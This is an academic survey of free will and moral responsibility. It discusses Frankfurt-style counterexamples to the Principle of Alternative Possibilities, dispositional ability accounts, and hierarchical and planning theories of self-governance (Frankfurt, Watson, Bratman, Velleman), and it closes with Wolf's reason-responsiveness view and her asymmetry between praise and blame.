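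Pereboom worries that blocking every other pathway makes the decision determined. He compares an atom that could swerve at any moment with one falling through a tube that fits it exactly. It is unclear whether the second atom's movement is undetermined. A follower of Frankfurt can answer that the tube does not push the atom downwards. If the objection is only that nothing else could have happened, it amounts to saying that Bob had no alternative. That shows he was not responsible only if we already accept the Principle of Alternative Possibilities.

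### Whether Jones keeps the ability to do otherwise

Defenders of ability accounts can deny that Black removes Jones's ability to decide otherwise. Fara, Smith and Vihvelin treat abilities as dispositions or something like them. They say that Jones keeps this ability as long as Black does nothing, just as the glass stays fragile until the sorcerer changes it.

Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* (2000), distinguishes two ways in which Black might work. If Black would act only when Jones began to make the wrong decision, then Jones can begin to make it and so has an alternative. If Black would act on some earlier sign, such as a blush, he could prevent Jones from beginning. Most philosophers assume that this second case leaves Jones with no alternative. Vihvelin replies that Black takes nothing from Jones by having a power that he does not use,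 just as the government could jail her but she is free to do what she likes as long as it does not.

Vihvelin illustrates this with a bet on a coin. Every morning, Black predicts how the coin would land that evening if he left it alone. If he foresees tails, he makes sure that it will land heads, perhaps by substituting a weighted coin. If he foresees heads, he does nothing. One day he foresees heads, and the coin lands heads. Vihvelin thinks that this toss was fair, because the coin had an even chance of landing tails. While Black is around, the coin never *will* land tails, but it does not follow that it never *could*. She says that anyone who infers that Jones could not have decided otherwise because he was never going to do so is reasoning like a fatalist.

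The analogy shows that Black changes neither the coin nor Jones. But locking a door doesn't change Ruth either, and she still can't go out. The question is whether what Black would do is, like the lock, part of the situation that determines what Jones is able to do.

Yishai Cohen argues that Black's plans take away Jones's ability to do otherwise. In his example, Julie is standing on a cliff, and an injured camper needs her help on another cliff, too far away for her to jump. She knows that Black has a device that would detect an involuntary sign that she was about to decide to step towards the camper, and that a bridge would then appear at once. Julie walks away because she does not want to miss a concert. Cohen thinks that she was able to help, and that the best explanation of this ability includes what Black would have done if the sign had occurred. He argues that if Black's plans can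 give Julie an ability, they can also take one away from Jones.

Vihvelin could say that Julie was not yet able to help, though she could have gained the ability by deciding to take the step. But Julie seems blameworthy for not helping, so Vihvelin would have to give up the principle she is defending. It is also not enough that Jones keeps a general ability. Ben, the swimmer tied to a chair, kept his, but nobody would blame him for failing to save the drowning child.

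In *Finking Frankfurt*, Cohen and Handfield (2007) argue against Smith. They grant that an intervener outside the agent may leave her dispositions intact, but they consider a standby mechanism that is part of her. Their example, taken from Frankfurt, is a drug user who takes her drug so regularly and willingly that she may not know she is addicted. If she ever went without it, an irresistible craving would make her take it. She seems as responsible as Jones, but she is not disposed to abstain, just as a glass whose own material would harden when struck is not fragile.

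Smith might reply that the addiction is not part of the person's real self and so only masks her disposition to abstain. But then an addict who hates her addiction would also have the ability to abstain, and the natural reason for excusing her is that she lacks that ability. Cohen and Handfield conclude that dispositions cannot provide the ability that the principle requires, but they leave open whether the principle is false, since another account of ability might save it.

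Jaster (2022) argues more broadly, in *The ability to do otherwise and the new dispositionalism*, that understanding how abilities work gives us no reason to think that the ability relevant to free will is compatible with either Black's presence or determinism. Dispositional compatibilists therefore need a further argument that Jones has this ability, just as they need one for Ruth, although Jaster's argument does not prove that he lacks it.

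### Leaving Black out of the picture

One such argument appeals to context. Jones could not have done otherwise if we hold Black's plans fixed, but he could have if we leave them out, and perhaps the principle uses "could have" in the second sense. Kaiserman once had some sympathy for this reply but rejects it in *Alternative possibilities in context*.

The principle is supposed to explain why we excuse people such as Ann, whose kleptomania makes her steal Cecilia's bag. So we need a sense of "could" in which Jones could have done otherwise but Ann could not. On List's account, we determine what an agent could have done by holding fixed her psychological state up to the time of the action. But Ann's state before the theft is compatible with someone giving her a serum that cures her just in time, so in this sense she too could have done otherwise, and the principle excuses hardly anyone. If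 we rule out the serum by holding her surroundings fixed, we need a reason not to hold Black's presence fixed in Jones's case.

Kaiserman then changes the story so that Ann steals the bag entirely for her own reasons. Her kleptomania is dormant, and would have made her steal it only if she had decided not to. Now she does seem responsible. The only relevant difference between the two stories is what caused the theft.

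Kaiserman thinks many critics have missed that Frankfurt's argument provides a method for constructing counterexamples and does not depend on any single one. We begin with a case in which someone supposedly has an excuse because she could not have done otherwise, in whatever sense a defender of the principle prefers. We then change the case so that her own reasons produce the action before the excusing factor can. She still could not have done otherwise in that sense, but she no longer has an excuse.

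The recipe would fail if what people could have done depended on what actually caused their actions. Joseph Campbell proposed such a view in 1997, arguing that when we ask what someone could have done, we need not hold fixed factors that played no part in causing her action. Sekatskaya and Schurz similarly hold fixed only the external facts that were causally relevant. On such views, Jones could have done otherwise, and so could Ann when her kleptomania was dormant, but not when it made her steal.

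These verdicts agree with our judgements of responsibility, but Kaiserman suspects that the causes alone explain them. He draws a comparison with the claim that a man is a bachelor only if he can walk on Mars. We could make this true by inventing a sense of "can" that depends on whether someone is an unmarried man, but that would not explain what makes him a bachelor. The objection is persuasive against anyone who adopts Campbell's sense of "could" just to save the principle. A compatibilist with other reasons for adopting it must still explain why responsibility depends on this ability and not directly on what caused the action.

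### Van Inwagen's unfed cat

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, thinks that the Principle of Alternative Possibilities matters much less than this literature suggests. He argues that blame requires the ability to do otherwise without relying on the principle. His argument concerns fault for states of affairs, such as a cat's being dead, and not responsibility for actions:

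1. If a state of affairs is someone's fault, there is something she did not do and should have done.
2. If she should have done it, then "You should do it" would have been the right answer if she had asked what to do.
3. That answer is right only if she was able to do it.
4. Therefore, if a state of affairs is someone's fault, she was at some point able to act otherwise than she did.

Henry has promised to feed van Inwagen's cat while van Inwagen is on holiday. Then the President invites Henry to Camp David for a week. Henry asks Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column, whether to decline. Appiah rightly tells him to stay at home and feed the cat. Henry is able to do so but goes to Camp David, and the cat starves.

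To support the third premise, van Inwagen imagines someone with a couple of hundred dollars in the bank who asks where to take a friend to dinner tonight. Recommending a restaurant in Paris would be absurd if the adviser knew that the person asking could not get there. The fourth statement includes the words "at some point" because what Henry should have done differently might lie far in the past, perhaps in how he behaved as an adolescent.

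Van Inwagen tests the argument by adding a neurosurgeon called Nellie, who wants Henry to go to Camp David and would make him change his mind if he decided to stay at home. Henry decides to go, so she does nothing. Van Inwagen thinks that "You should stay at home and feed the cat" is no longer the right answer, because Henry cannot do it. He asks how Appiah, if he knew about Nellie, could be right to advise Henry to do something he knew Henry could not do.

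In van Inwagen's story, Henry could at least have decided to stay, since Nellie would have acted only after that decision. For a stricter test, suppose she would have acted on an earlier sign, and Henry had no earlier opportunity to do anything differently either. He still thinks and does just what he would have without her. If the cat's death is his fault when Nellie is absent, it is hard to believe that her unused plans excuse him. Anyone who agrees must reject one of the premises.

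The first premise is plausible in ordinary cases. If Henry had unknowingly brought home a virus that was harmless to people but fatal to cats, his cat's death would not be his fault, because there was nothing he should have done differently. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a few philosophers deny a related premise, that a person is to blame for an action only if she ought not to have done it. They could say that Henry is at fault because he knowingly left the cat to starve for the sake of a trip, even if there was nothing else he should have done. Widerker would ask them what Henry should have done instead. They have no good answer if Henry could not have done anything else, though they can still criticise his reasons.

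It may be better to question the connection between advice and blame. Advice helps people choose among the things they can do, so it would be pointless for Appiah to recommend staying, but that does not show that Henry treated the cat as he should have. Van Inwagen replies that if the "ought" of advice differed from the "ought" of morality, a columnist could be right to tell a reader to do something that a correct moral principle forbids. His reply shows at most that good moral advice cannot conflict with morality, not that moral principles do not apply when no advice would help. Van Inwagen himself allows that, with Nellie present, perhaps neither "Go" nor "Stay" is the right answer.

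The argument also covers only blame. People who do something praiseworthy usually do what they should, so we cannot infer that they were able to do something else. Nor does the argument show that determinism rules out blame. A defender of an ability account can accept every step and say that Henry was able to feed the cat even if determinism is true. Whether he was able to depends on what "able" means. Kittle (2021), in *How (not) to think about the sense of 'able'*, argues that van Inwagen sets too high a standard when he requires the sort of ability that would allow someone to make a promise.

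### Determinism without the Principle of Alternative Possibilities

If Frankfurt is right, the argument from alternatives does not show that determinism rules out responsibility. A compatibilist can accept the Consequence Argument, and so agree that Ruth could not have gone out if determinism is true, but still hold her responsible for breaking her promise.

Determinism may threaten Ruth's responsibility in another way. The device in her brain never does anything, so we could remove it without changing how she came to stay at home. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settle every step of her deliberation, and we could not remove them and leave her decision as it was. An incompatibilist can therefore accept Frankfurt's verdict about Jones and still say that determinism rules out responsibility because of how it produces our actions.

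Van Inwagen also devised a version of the Consequence Argument that does not mention alternatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this "Direct Argument", it runs roughly as follows:

1. If determinism is true, Ruth's staying at home is an inevitable consequence of the distant past and the laws, and she is not responsible for either of them.
2. If a person is not responsible for one thing, and another is an inevitable consequence of it, she is not responsible for the other thing either.
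3. Therefore, if determinism is true, Ruth is not responsible for staying at home.

A Frankfurt case also challenges the second premise. Ruth is not responsible for the device, and once it is working, her staying at home is inevitable, yet she still seems responsible for staying. An incompatibilist can answer by restricting the premise to consequences caused by whatever the person is not responsible for. The device would then no longer provide a counterexample, because it did not cause her to stay, but the premise would still apply to the distant past. To reject the restricted premise, a compatibilist has to explain how Ruth can be responsible for a decision that the past actually produced.

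## Acting from motives one endorses

In his 1969 defence of responsibility without alternatives, Frankfurt relied on the idea of doing something because one really wants to, but he did not explain it. This idea can't just mean acting on one's strongest desire, because people sometimes act intentionally on desires they wish they did not have.

Suppose that Ruth's door is open and she has neither a phobia nor a device in her brain. She has promised to visit a friend at noon, thinks she should go and would like to go. But there is gin in the kitchen, and she has a craving for drink that she hates and cannot resist. She stays home and drinks. No external obstacle keeps her in, so by Hobbes's definition she is at liberty to leave. Yet she does not seem to be governing herself. A defender of a self-governance account has to explain why, since the craving is as much a part of her mind as her wish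 to see her friend.

### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

The best-known explanation comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He calls a desire to do something, such as to drink or to go out, a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. By a person's "will" he means the first-order desire that actually moves her to act, so Ruth's will at noon is her desire for gin. A person's will may not be the desire she intended to act on, since a stronger one can move her instead.

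Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know what it is like to crave a drug. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it, so he does not want this desire to move him to act. A person has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. Ruth has one, because she wants to act on her desire to keep her promise.

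A creature with no second-order volitions is a "wanton". Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults sometimes act wantonly. A wanton may be good at working out how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on. Frankfurt thinks having second-order volitions is essential to being a person. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this "a bit stipulative", since we would ordinarily still count an adult without such volitions as a person.

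He illustrates the theory with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, always without success. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which of them moves him. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

Frankfurt says that the unwilling addict "identifies" with his desire to abstain by forming a second-order volition in its favour, and so withdraws from his desire for the drug. The addict can therefore sensibly say that the force making him take the drug is not his own, although the desire is literally his. Ruth can say the same about her craving.

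### Acting freely and having a free will

Frankfurt separates two things that are easily confused:

- A person acts freely, or of her own free will, if she does what she wants to do because she wants to, and the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by.
- A person's will is free only if she is free to have whatever will she wants. Whichever first-order desire is her will, she could have made another one her will instead.

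He holds that moral responsibility requires acting freely but does not require a free will. His verdicts on the addicts are as follows:

| Addict | Does he want his craving to move him? | Does he take the drug freely? | Is his will free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | No | No | No |
| Wanton | He has no preference | Frankfurt does not say | No |
| Willing | Yes | Yes | No |

The willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But Frankfurt thinks the addict takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it. His desire for the drug moves him to act both because he is addicted and because he wants it to. T. M. Scanlon observes that it is only a coincidence that the addict wants to act on the desire that moves him.

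In the 1971 article, an ability to do otherwise is therefore a condition of having a free will. Frankfurt calls how to understand this ability a "vexed question" and leaves it open because he thinks it has no bearing on responsibility. He also says that his theory appears to be neutral about determinism, which is easy to accept for acting freely. But if determinism is true, a person can have a free will in the 1971 sense only if she could have had a different will, so a compatibilist who wants to keep that part of the theory still needs an account of "could".

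Frankfurt (2005) gives a simpler definition in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, from his 2004 lectures. He says that a person's will is free when the desire that governs her action agrees with her higher-order volition about which desire should govern it. On this definition, the willing addict seems to have a free will after all. In 1971, Frankfurt had thought that a person might feel the lack of free will if she realised that her will matched her second-order volitions only by chance. In the lectures, he says that even blind chance could produce the harmony that constitutes free will. The new definition does not mention alternatives, but it no longer distinguishes someone who can shape her will from someone whose will merely happens to suit her.

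### The regress of endorsement

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. When Ruth's craving conflicts with her wish to keep her promise, a further desire about the two seems only to add another desire to the conflict, and it is unclear why it should count as Ruth's own view. She could be a wanton about her second-order volitions, not caring which of them prevails.

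It is natural to answer that the second-order volition must be her own too. But if we explain this in the same way as before, we need a third-order volition, and so on. Let D₁ be her desire to keep her promise, D₂ her volition that D₁ should move her, and D₃ a volition in favour of D₂:

- D₁ is truly hers: she has D₂, and D₂ is truly hers.
- D₂ is truly hers: she has D₃, and D₃ is truly hers.
- D₃ is truly hers: she has D₄, and D₄ is truly hers.

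Like the regress of choosing that faced the conditional analysis, this regress is vicious, because it never settles whether D₁ is truly hers. We could stop it by dropping the requirement that D₂ be truly hers, but then we would have no explanation of why D₂ determines where she stands.

Frankfurt had foreseen this difficulty and wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, their commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work need not ask whether they want to want this. Watson replies that if a decisive commitment is just a refusal to ask further questions, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, then the commitment itself makes the desire one's own, and the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to courses of action.

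Watson thinks people usually judge what to do before they form any second-order volition. Ruth begins by asking whether to visit her friend, not which of her desires she would like to act on. If she concludes that she should go, the reasons that persuaded her are also reasons for wanting her desire to go to be effective. She may then form a second-order volition, but it results from her judgement about what to do and is not the source of that judgement's authority.

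### Watson on valuing and desiring

Watson's own account develops a distinction he finds in Plato between desiring something and valuing it, or thinking it good. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. They attach no value at all to these acts, not even a value that other considerations outweigh. In other cases people value what they desire, but the desire is out of proportion to the value they place on it. Ruth might think a drink is pleasant, but not nearly as important as keeping her promise.

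The difference lies in where a desire comes from, not in what it is for. A man may want to eat because he is hungry or because he thinks he needs nourishment. His hunger can persist whatever he thinks about the value of eating. Desires other than appetites can also conflict with a person's values. Someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married.

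Watson describes a person's "valuational system" as the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her "motivational system" consists of the considerations that actually move her. A free agent has the capacity to translate her values into action, and unfree action is possible because the two systems can differ. When Ruth drinks, the two differ, which is why her own will seems to be an obstacle to what she most wants.

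Watson thinks values need no higher-order endorsement because no one can stand back from all of them at once. Ruth can reject one of her principles only on the basis of others she still accepts. If she rejected them all, she would have no point of view left from which to judge anything.

This shows that she must have some values, but not that she identifies with each of them. J. David Velleman objected in 1992 that people can be alienated from values that still influence them. It is also hard to tell what someone's values are. At noon, Ruth may tell herself that a drink is just what she needs, and believe it only as long as the craving lasts. Watson suggests that her values are the principles and ends she would say, in a calm and honest moment, define a good and defensible life.

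Even in a cool moment, though, people can fully endorse doing something they do not think best. Someone might spend the afternoon reading a trashy novel, admit that there are better ways to spend it, and feel no conflict. Her action does not follow her judgement about what is best, but nothing has overpowered her. Watson acknowledged in 1987 that his account had trouble with such cases.

### Wholeheartedness and satisfaction

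Frankfurt tried twice more to stop the regress. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he used the analogy of checking a sum. Someone can check the result, then check the check, and so on, but she can stop without being arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person can identify with a desire by deciding to stand behind it when she expects that further reflection would not change her mind. The decision makes the desire fully her own. If no conflict remains in her higher-order attitudes, she is wholehearted. She may still have an opposing desire, but she is no longer undecided about it.

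This explains why she can reasonably stop reflecting, but not why her decision has authority. A decision is one more event in a person's mind, and she may feel alienated from it too. Ruth might decide in a panic to give up drink for ever and soon feel that the decision had nothing to do with her.

In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt therefore appealed to satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no tendency to change her attitude to it. Satisfaction is the absence of restlessness or resistance, rather than a further attitude of approval, so nothing remains for a still higher attitude to endorse, and the regress stops. In his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt goes further and treats identification with one's own thoughts and desires as the normal condition, so that only rejecting a desire requires explanation. Frankfurt compares a rejected desire, such as a sudden impulse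 to jump out of a window, to a muscular spasm.

However, a person may lack any tendency to change, but for bad reasons. Suppose Ruth has fought her craving for gin for years and is now too depressed to care. She feels no resistance when she pours a drink, but she does not seem to govern herself any better than she did when she fought the craving. Peeters argues in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that both identification and satisfaction end the regress, but that identification is too strong a criterion for being a person and satisfaction is too weak.

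In 1992, Frankfurt tried to exclude cases like Ruth's by requiring that satisfaction result from the person's understanding of her own condition. But if this means that she has assessed her condition and found it acceptable, we can ask why that assessment represents her own view. If it means only that she is aware of it, Ruth may count as satisfied despite her depression. In the lectures, he accepts that we can take responsibility for our desires even "in weary resignation". This is plausible for someone who has come to accept a bad temper, but much less so for someone who has given up from exhaustion.

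*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends Frankfurt's approach against critics who say it lacks a normative foundation. It reads him as mainly trying to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about. If so, the depressed Ruth is an even more awkward case for him, because she is completely passive.

### Bratman's self-governing policies

Michael Bratman looks for the agent's point of view in her plans. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) begins from three features of adult humans. They reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies, and they think of themselves as agents who persist through long activities. A policy is a general plan for a certain kind of situation, such as a plan to answer letters on the day they arrive.

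Some policies are about how to deliberate. Ruth may have a policy of giving her craving no weight when she decides how to spend the day, and of giving promises a good deal of weight. Bratman calls these "self-governing policies". Adopting one settles how a person will reason in future unless she reconsiders it, so these policies are more than desires about desires. They also differ from judgements that something is good, so people with the same values may have different policies.

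Bratman explains their authority using a broadly Lockean theory of personal identity:

1. What makes someone the same person over time consists partly in psychological connections, such as remembering what she did and carrying out what she earlier intended.
2. Plans and policies have the function of creating and maintaining these connections. Today's part of a plan refers back to what she has done and forward to what she will do.
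3. Self-governing policies organise her practical reasoning in this way throughout her life.
4. Therefore, when these policies guide her action, it is she who guides it.

A self-governing policy gets its authority from what it does, so it needs no higher-level endorsement and the regress does not start. A review of Bratman's collection *Structures of Agency* explains why he does not give every intention the same authority. People can form intentions against their better judgement and feel alienated from what they then do. Ruth intends to pour the gin, but that intention does not organise her life.

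The fourth step is the hardest to accept. A policy may have organised someone's life for decades and now feel confining. Bratman partly answers this by adopting Frankfurt's requirement of satisfaction. A policy represents a person's standpoint only if she is satisfied with it, meaning that it does not conflict with her other policies about what to treat as a reason. This is less vulnerable to the objection about depression, because the policy must also organise her life. The depressed Ruth no longer plans anything, so the absence of conflict gives her craving no authority. But a person could still be uneasy about an old policy without having any policy against it, and Bratman's account gives that unease little importance.

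Policies and plans are especially useful when values do not settle what to do. In Sartre's example, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He cannot compare the values behind these options, so Watson's account does not determine which choice would be his own. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that the young man can govern himself whichever he chooses. But if he decides to stay and then changes his mind without learning anything new, he governs himself less well over time, even if he governs himself at each moment.

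Self-governance over time also differs from successful self-management. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. His plan worked, but according to Bratman he was not governing himself while the ropes held him. If Ruth arranged for her friend to carry her out of the house at noon, she too would manage her craving without governing herself at the time.

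### Velleman on the agent's part in action

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman argued that the usual explanation of action leaves out the agent. According to that explanation, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes the body to move. He imagined meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies grow sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had already formed into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision made his replies sharper. His desires caused the decision, which caused his behaviour, but he feels that his resentment was speaking, rather than he himself.

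Velleman looked for a motive that weighs reasons and sides with the better ones, as we think the agent does, because he did not want to add a self that stands outside the ordinary causes of behaviour. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When Ruth decides what to do, this desire adds its strength to whichever of her other motives seems to give her the best reason. If the combination moves her, she has taken part in the action. Her craving moves her in spite of this desire when she drinks.

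This desire is a good candidate because it is hard to disown. If Ruth asked whether she should go on caring about reasons, she would be asking for a reason, and so acting on that same desire. Watson had said that a person can stand back from any one of her values but not from all of them at once. Velleman identifies a single motive that she cannot stand back from while she is deliberating.

The drawback of Velleman's account is that every agent has the motive it relies on. That motive explains why Ruth takes part in her own actions, but it doesn't show what she in particular stands for, as her values and policies do. The account is therefore better at distinguishing a full action from something that merely happens through a person than at identifying which of two conflicting good reasons she sides with. Bratman's policies are more useful for the latter.

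### Determinism and unavoidable actions

None of these accounts requires determinism to be false. They explain self-governance by how a person's action relates to her volitions, values, policies or concern for reasons, and these attitudes can guide action even if determinism is true. In his lectures, Frankfurt calls the supposed conflict between free will and determinism a "red herring". He thinks determinism threatens our power, because we cannot design our lives from scratch, but not our freedom.

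Watson makes a similar point in answer to Isaiah Berlin, who had asked why, if determinism were true, we should treat anyone differently from a kleptomaniac. Watson replies that a kleptomaniac is unfree because his desire to steal is independent of his values, and that he would be unfree even if the desire arose at random. Watson claims only to have removed one objection to compatibilism, not to have defended it as a whole.

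Frankfurt also doubts that freedom from causes is worth wanting. Chisholm held that a free agent causes something in her brain that no earlier event causes. Frankfurt objects that Chisholm gives no reason to deny that a rabbit does this whenever it moves its leg. He adds that Chisholm doesn't explain why anyone should care about having this power, since a person with it might notice no difference in her experience.

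An incompatibilist can answer that Ruth's values and policies also came from outside her, so acting on them does not make her the ultimate source of what she does. Frankfurt rejects the demand that she be the ultimate source. He thinks what matters is whether a person now takes responsibility for her character by identifying with parts of it, whereas Aristotle thought we are responsible for our characters because we helped to form them. Frankfurt's view is harder to believe if someone else has secretly implanted the identification.

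On these accounts, a person can also govern herself when she could not have done otherwise. Suppose Ruth stays in to finish a novel while the neuroscientist's device stands by. The device never acts, so she governs herself as well as she would without it. Suppose instead that she has the irresistible craving but welcomes it, and would rather spend the day drinking gin than seeing her friend. Frankfurt's verdict on the willing addict applies to her. Bratman can agree if her policies guide her action, but not if the craving alone produces the action, which merely happens to fit her policies.

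Watson's position is less clear, because he describes freedom as the ability to get what one most wants and says that unfree agents lack this ability. He admits that he needs a further argument to show that they are unable to get what they most want, rather than merely failing to get it. If "unable" covered everything that the past and the laws of nature rule out, everyone who acted against her values in a deterministic world would be unable to do otherwise. Watson needs a narrower sense of the word, so his account does not entirely escape the questions that face ability accounts.

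### Weakness of will

This matters most when someone acts against her better judgement without any irresistible craving. Suppose Ruth thinks she should visit her friend and wants to be someone who keeps her promises, but she is enjoying her novel and stays in to read the next chapter. In the everyday sense, she could easily have put the book down, and her friend is entitled to be annoyed.

Her values and second-order volitions conflict with what she does, just as they did when she drank the gin. If acting freely requires acting in line with them, she does not act freely in either case. And if responsibility requires acting freely, as Frankfurt held in 1971, she is not responsible for breaking her promise. Ordinary weakness of will would then be an excuse. Watson conceded in a footnote that the distinction between valuing and desiring does not separate weakness from compulsion.

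One reply is that Ruth did identify with her desire to read, at least for the moment. This may be true of some people who give in to temptation, but others feel ashamed even as they do it. Another reply draws on Frankfurt's lectures, where he says that we are no longer responsible for what a desire leads us to do if we renounce it and struggle "conscientiously" against it. Ruth did not struggle against her wish to read, so she has no such excuse. But then her responsibility depends on what she could reasonably have done to resist, not only on whether her desires agree.

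Watson returned to the question in 1977 and argued that a weak person gives in to a desire she would have resisted with normal self-control, whereas a compulsive desire would defeat even normal self-control. This distinguishes the novel from the gin, but only by comparing what Ruth did with what someone with ordinary capacities would have done, so it relies on more than the structure of her own motives.

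A craving or a good story can also change a person's judgement for a while. At noon, Ruth may rank reading above her visit, though she did not at eleven and will not at one. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, asks whether an earlier policy can sometimes override what someone ranks highest at the moment of action. He sees a danger of counting the same reasons twice, since people normally adopt policies because of how they rank their options. His account of the authority of policies offers a way to avoid this problem. If Ruth's policy of keeping promises represents where she stands over time, it may override her ranking at noon. If she follows that ranking instead, she may fail to govern herself even though she does what she then thinks best.

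Bratman and Velleman can also treat self-governance as an achievement that responsibility does not always require. On this view, Ruth does not govern herself when she reads on, but she is still to blame. This is probably right, but it means that a theory of self-governance does not fully explain responsibility. We still need to know what makes Ruth responsible when she acts against her own standpoint.

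### Huckleberry Finn

People can also act well by failing to live up to their values. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is robbing the owner, and decides he ought to turn Jim in. When two men looking for runaways question him, he finds he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

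Huck's second-order volition, as far as he has one, is to be moved by what he believes is his duty. If so, the 1971 theory implies that he acts against his will, like the unwilling addict. Yet he seems to deserve credit for protecting Jim, and his sympathy seems to be his own. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 1999 that he is praiseworthy because his kindness is more deeply part of him than his opinions about slavery are.

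Huck thinks the matter over and concludes that he ought to give Jim up, and he has no other principle to set against that conclusion. This is a problem for a follower of Watson, who might say that Huck has only absorbed his belief in slavery from the people around him, like the guilt about divorce. Bratman has a similar difficulty if Huck has a general policy of giving weight to owners' rights but no policy of giving weight to a slave's wish to be free. If Huck thinks he has most reason to betray Jim, Velleman's account implies that he plays less of a part in saving Jim than he would have played in betraying him.

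Frankfurt's later lectures are more helpful. He describes people who judge that an action is right, or even required, but cannot bring themselves to do it. He thinks this inability can come from what a person loves, and that love is more basic to who she is than her judgements about value. Huck cares about Jim, so his failure to betray Jim may express his will better than his plan to do so. But in the same lectures Frankfurt says that a desire we reject can move us only "against our will", and Huck thinks his reluctance is a fault. Frankfurt has to decide whether Huck's love for Jim or his opinion of that love is the better guide to his will.

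Siding with Huck's love seems right. He deserves credit for acting on it partly because Jim's humanity is an excellent reason to protect Jim, and Huck's sympathy is a response to that humanity, even though Huck would not call it a reason. The depth of his love alone can't justify siding with it, because a cruel person's hatred may be just as deep and just as much at odds with her principles, and she would be more to blame for acting on it.

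## Responsiveness to reasons

Huck's sympathy is a response to a good reason, and several compatibilists have built theories around this kind of response. They hold that people are free and responsible if they can recognise reasons and act on them. Like ability accounts, these theories concern what an agent is capable of, including how she would respond to reasons she does not have. But these compatibilists share Frankfurt's interest in the process that actually leads to an action, and they accept that people can be responsible for at least some things they could not have avoided doing.

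### JoJo, the dictator's son

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, objected to theories like Frankfurt's and Watson's with the case of JoJo, the favourite son of a small country's sadistic dictator. JoJo receives a special education, watches his father at work, and grows up to imprison and torture people on a whim. Nobody forces him to. When he thinks about his desires he fully approves of them, so he has the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires, and his actions agree with his values, as Watson requires. Wolf nonetheless doubts that he is responsible, since someone with his upbringing could hardly have turned out differently and he cannot see that his conduct is wrong.

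Wolf thinks JoJo lacks sanity, by which she means the ability to understand what one is doing and to tell right from wrong. She does not think responsibility requires having created one's own character, which nobody could do. Unlike JoJo, though, other people can notice their faults and try to correct them.

Her argument depends on our agreeing that JoJo is not responsible. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker collected data on what people think about him, and the results did not seem to support her. This weakens an argument that appeals to common intuitions, though it doesn't prove that JoJo is responsible.

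### Wolf on praise and blame

In her 1990 book *Freedom within Reason*, Wolf held that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. In *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (1992), Fischer and Ravizza explain that this requirement combines the abilities to know what is right and to act on that knowledge. JoJo lacks the ability to know what is right. Ruth lacks the ability to act on that knowledge when she has an irresistible craving for gin, but not when she breaks her promise because she is enjoying a novel. Wolf can therefore distinguish weakness from compulsion, which Watson could not do by distinguishing valuing from desiring.

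Wolf does not require an ability to act against reason. A person with that ability could ignore every consideration that mattered to her and choose on no basis, and Wolf sees no reason to want it. This leads to an unusual view, which Wolf (1980) had already defended in *Asymmetrical freedom*, that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not. Suppose a woman sees a boy drowning and jumps in to save him without deliberating. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have done anything else. She still deserves praise, because being able to let him drown would not have made her freer in any way worth caring about. But if a terrible childhood has left someone unable to do the right thing, it seems unreasonable to blame him for doing wrong.

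Wolf therefore needs an account of the ability to do otherwise whenever someone acts badly, and if the Consequence Argument is sound, determinism removes that ability. Wolf replies that the ability is psychological. A wrongdoer has it if his psychological history and the laws of psychology left a better choice open. This is possible even if physics is deterministic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, her view makes her a compatibilist about blame and physical determinism but an incompatibilist about blame and psychological determinism. Her reply resembles List's and faces the same objection about luck.

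Fischer and Ravizza also deny that praise and blame differ in this way. In their first example, Martha rescues a drowning child. If she had considered not doing so, overwhelming guilt would have forced her to save the child, but the thought never occurs to her. In the second, Joe pushes a child off a pier for his own perverse reasons, while Max stands by with a device that would have made Joe do it if Joe had wavered. Neither Martha nor Joe could have done otherwise, yet she deserves praise and he deserves blame.

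They think Wolf generalised from too few cases. In her examples of people who escape blame, whatever made the wrongdoing unavoidable also produced it, whereas Max's device does nothing. She could restrict her claim to cases in which whatever makes an action unavoidable also helps to produce it. The woman who saves the boy would still deserve praise, and Joe would no longer be a counterexample. But if determinism is true and makes our actions unavoidable, the distant past both helps to produce everything we do and makes it unavoidable, so the restricted claim would excuse every wrongdoer.

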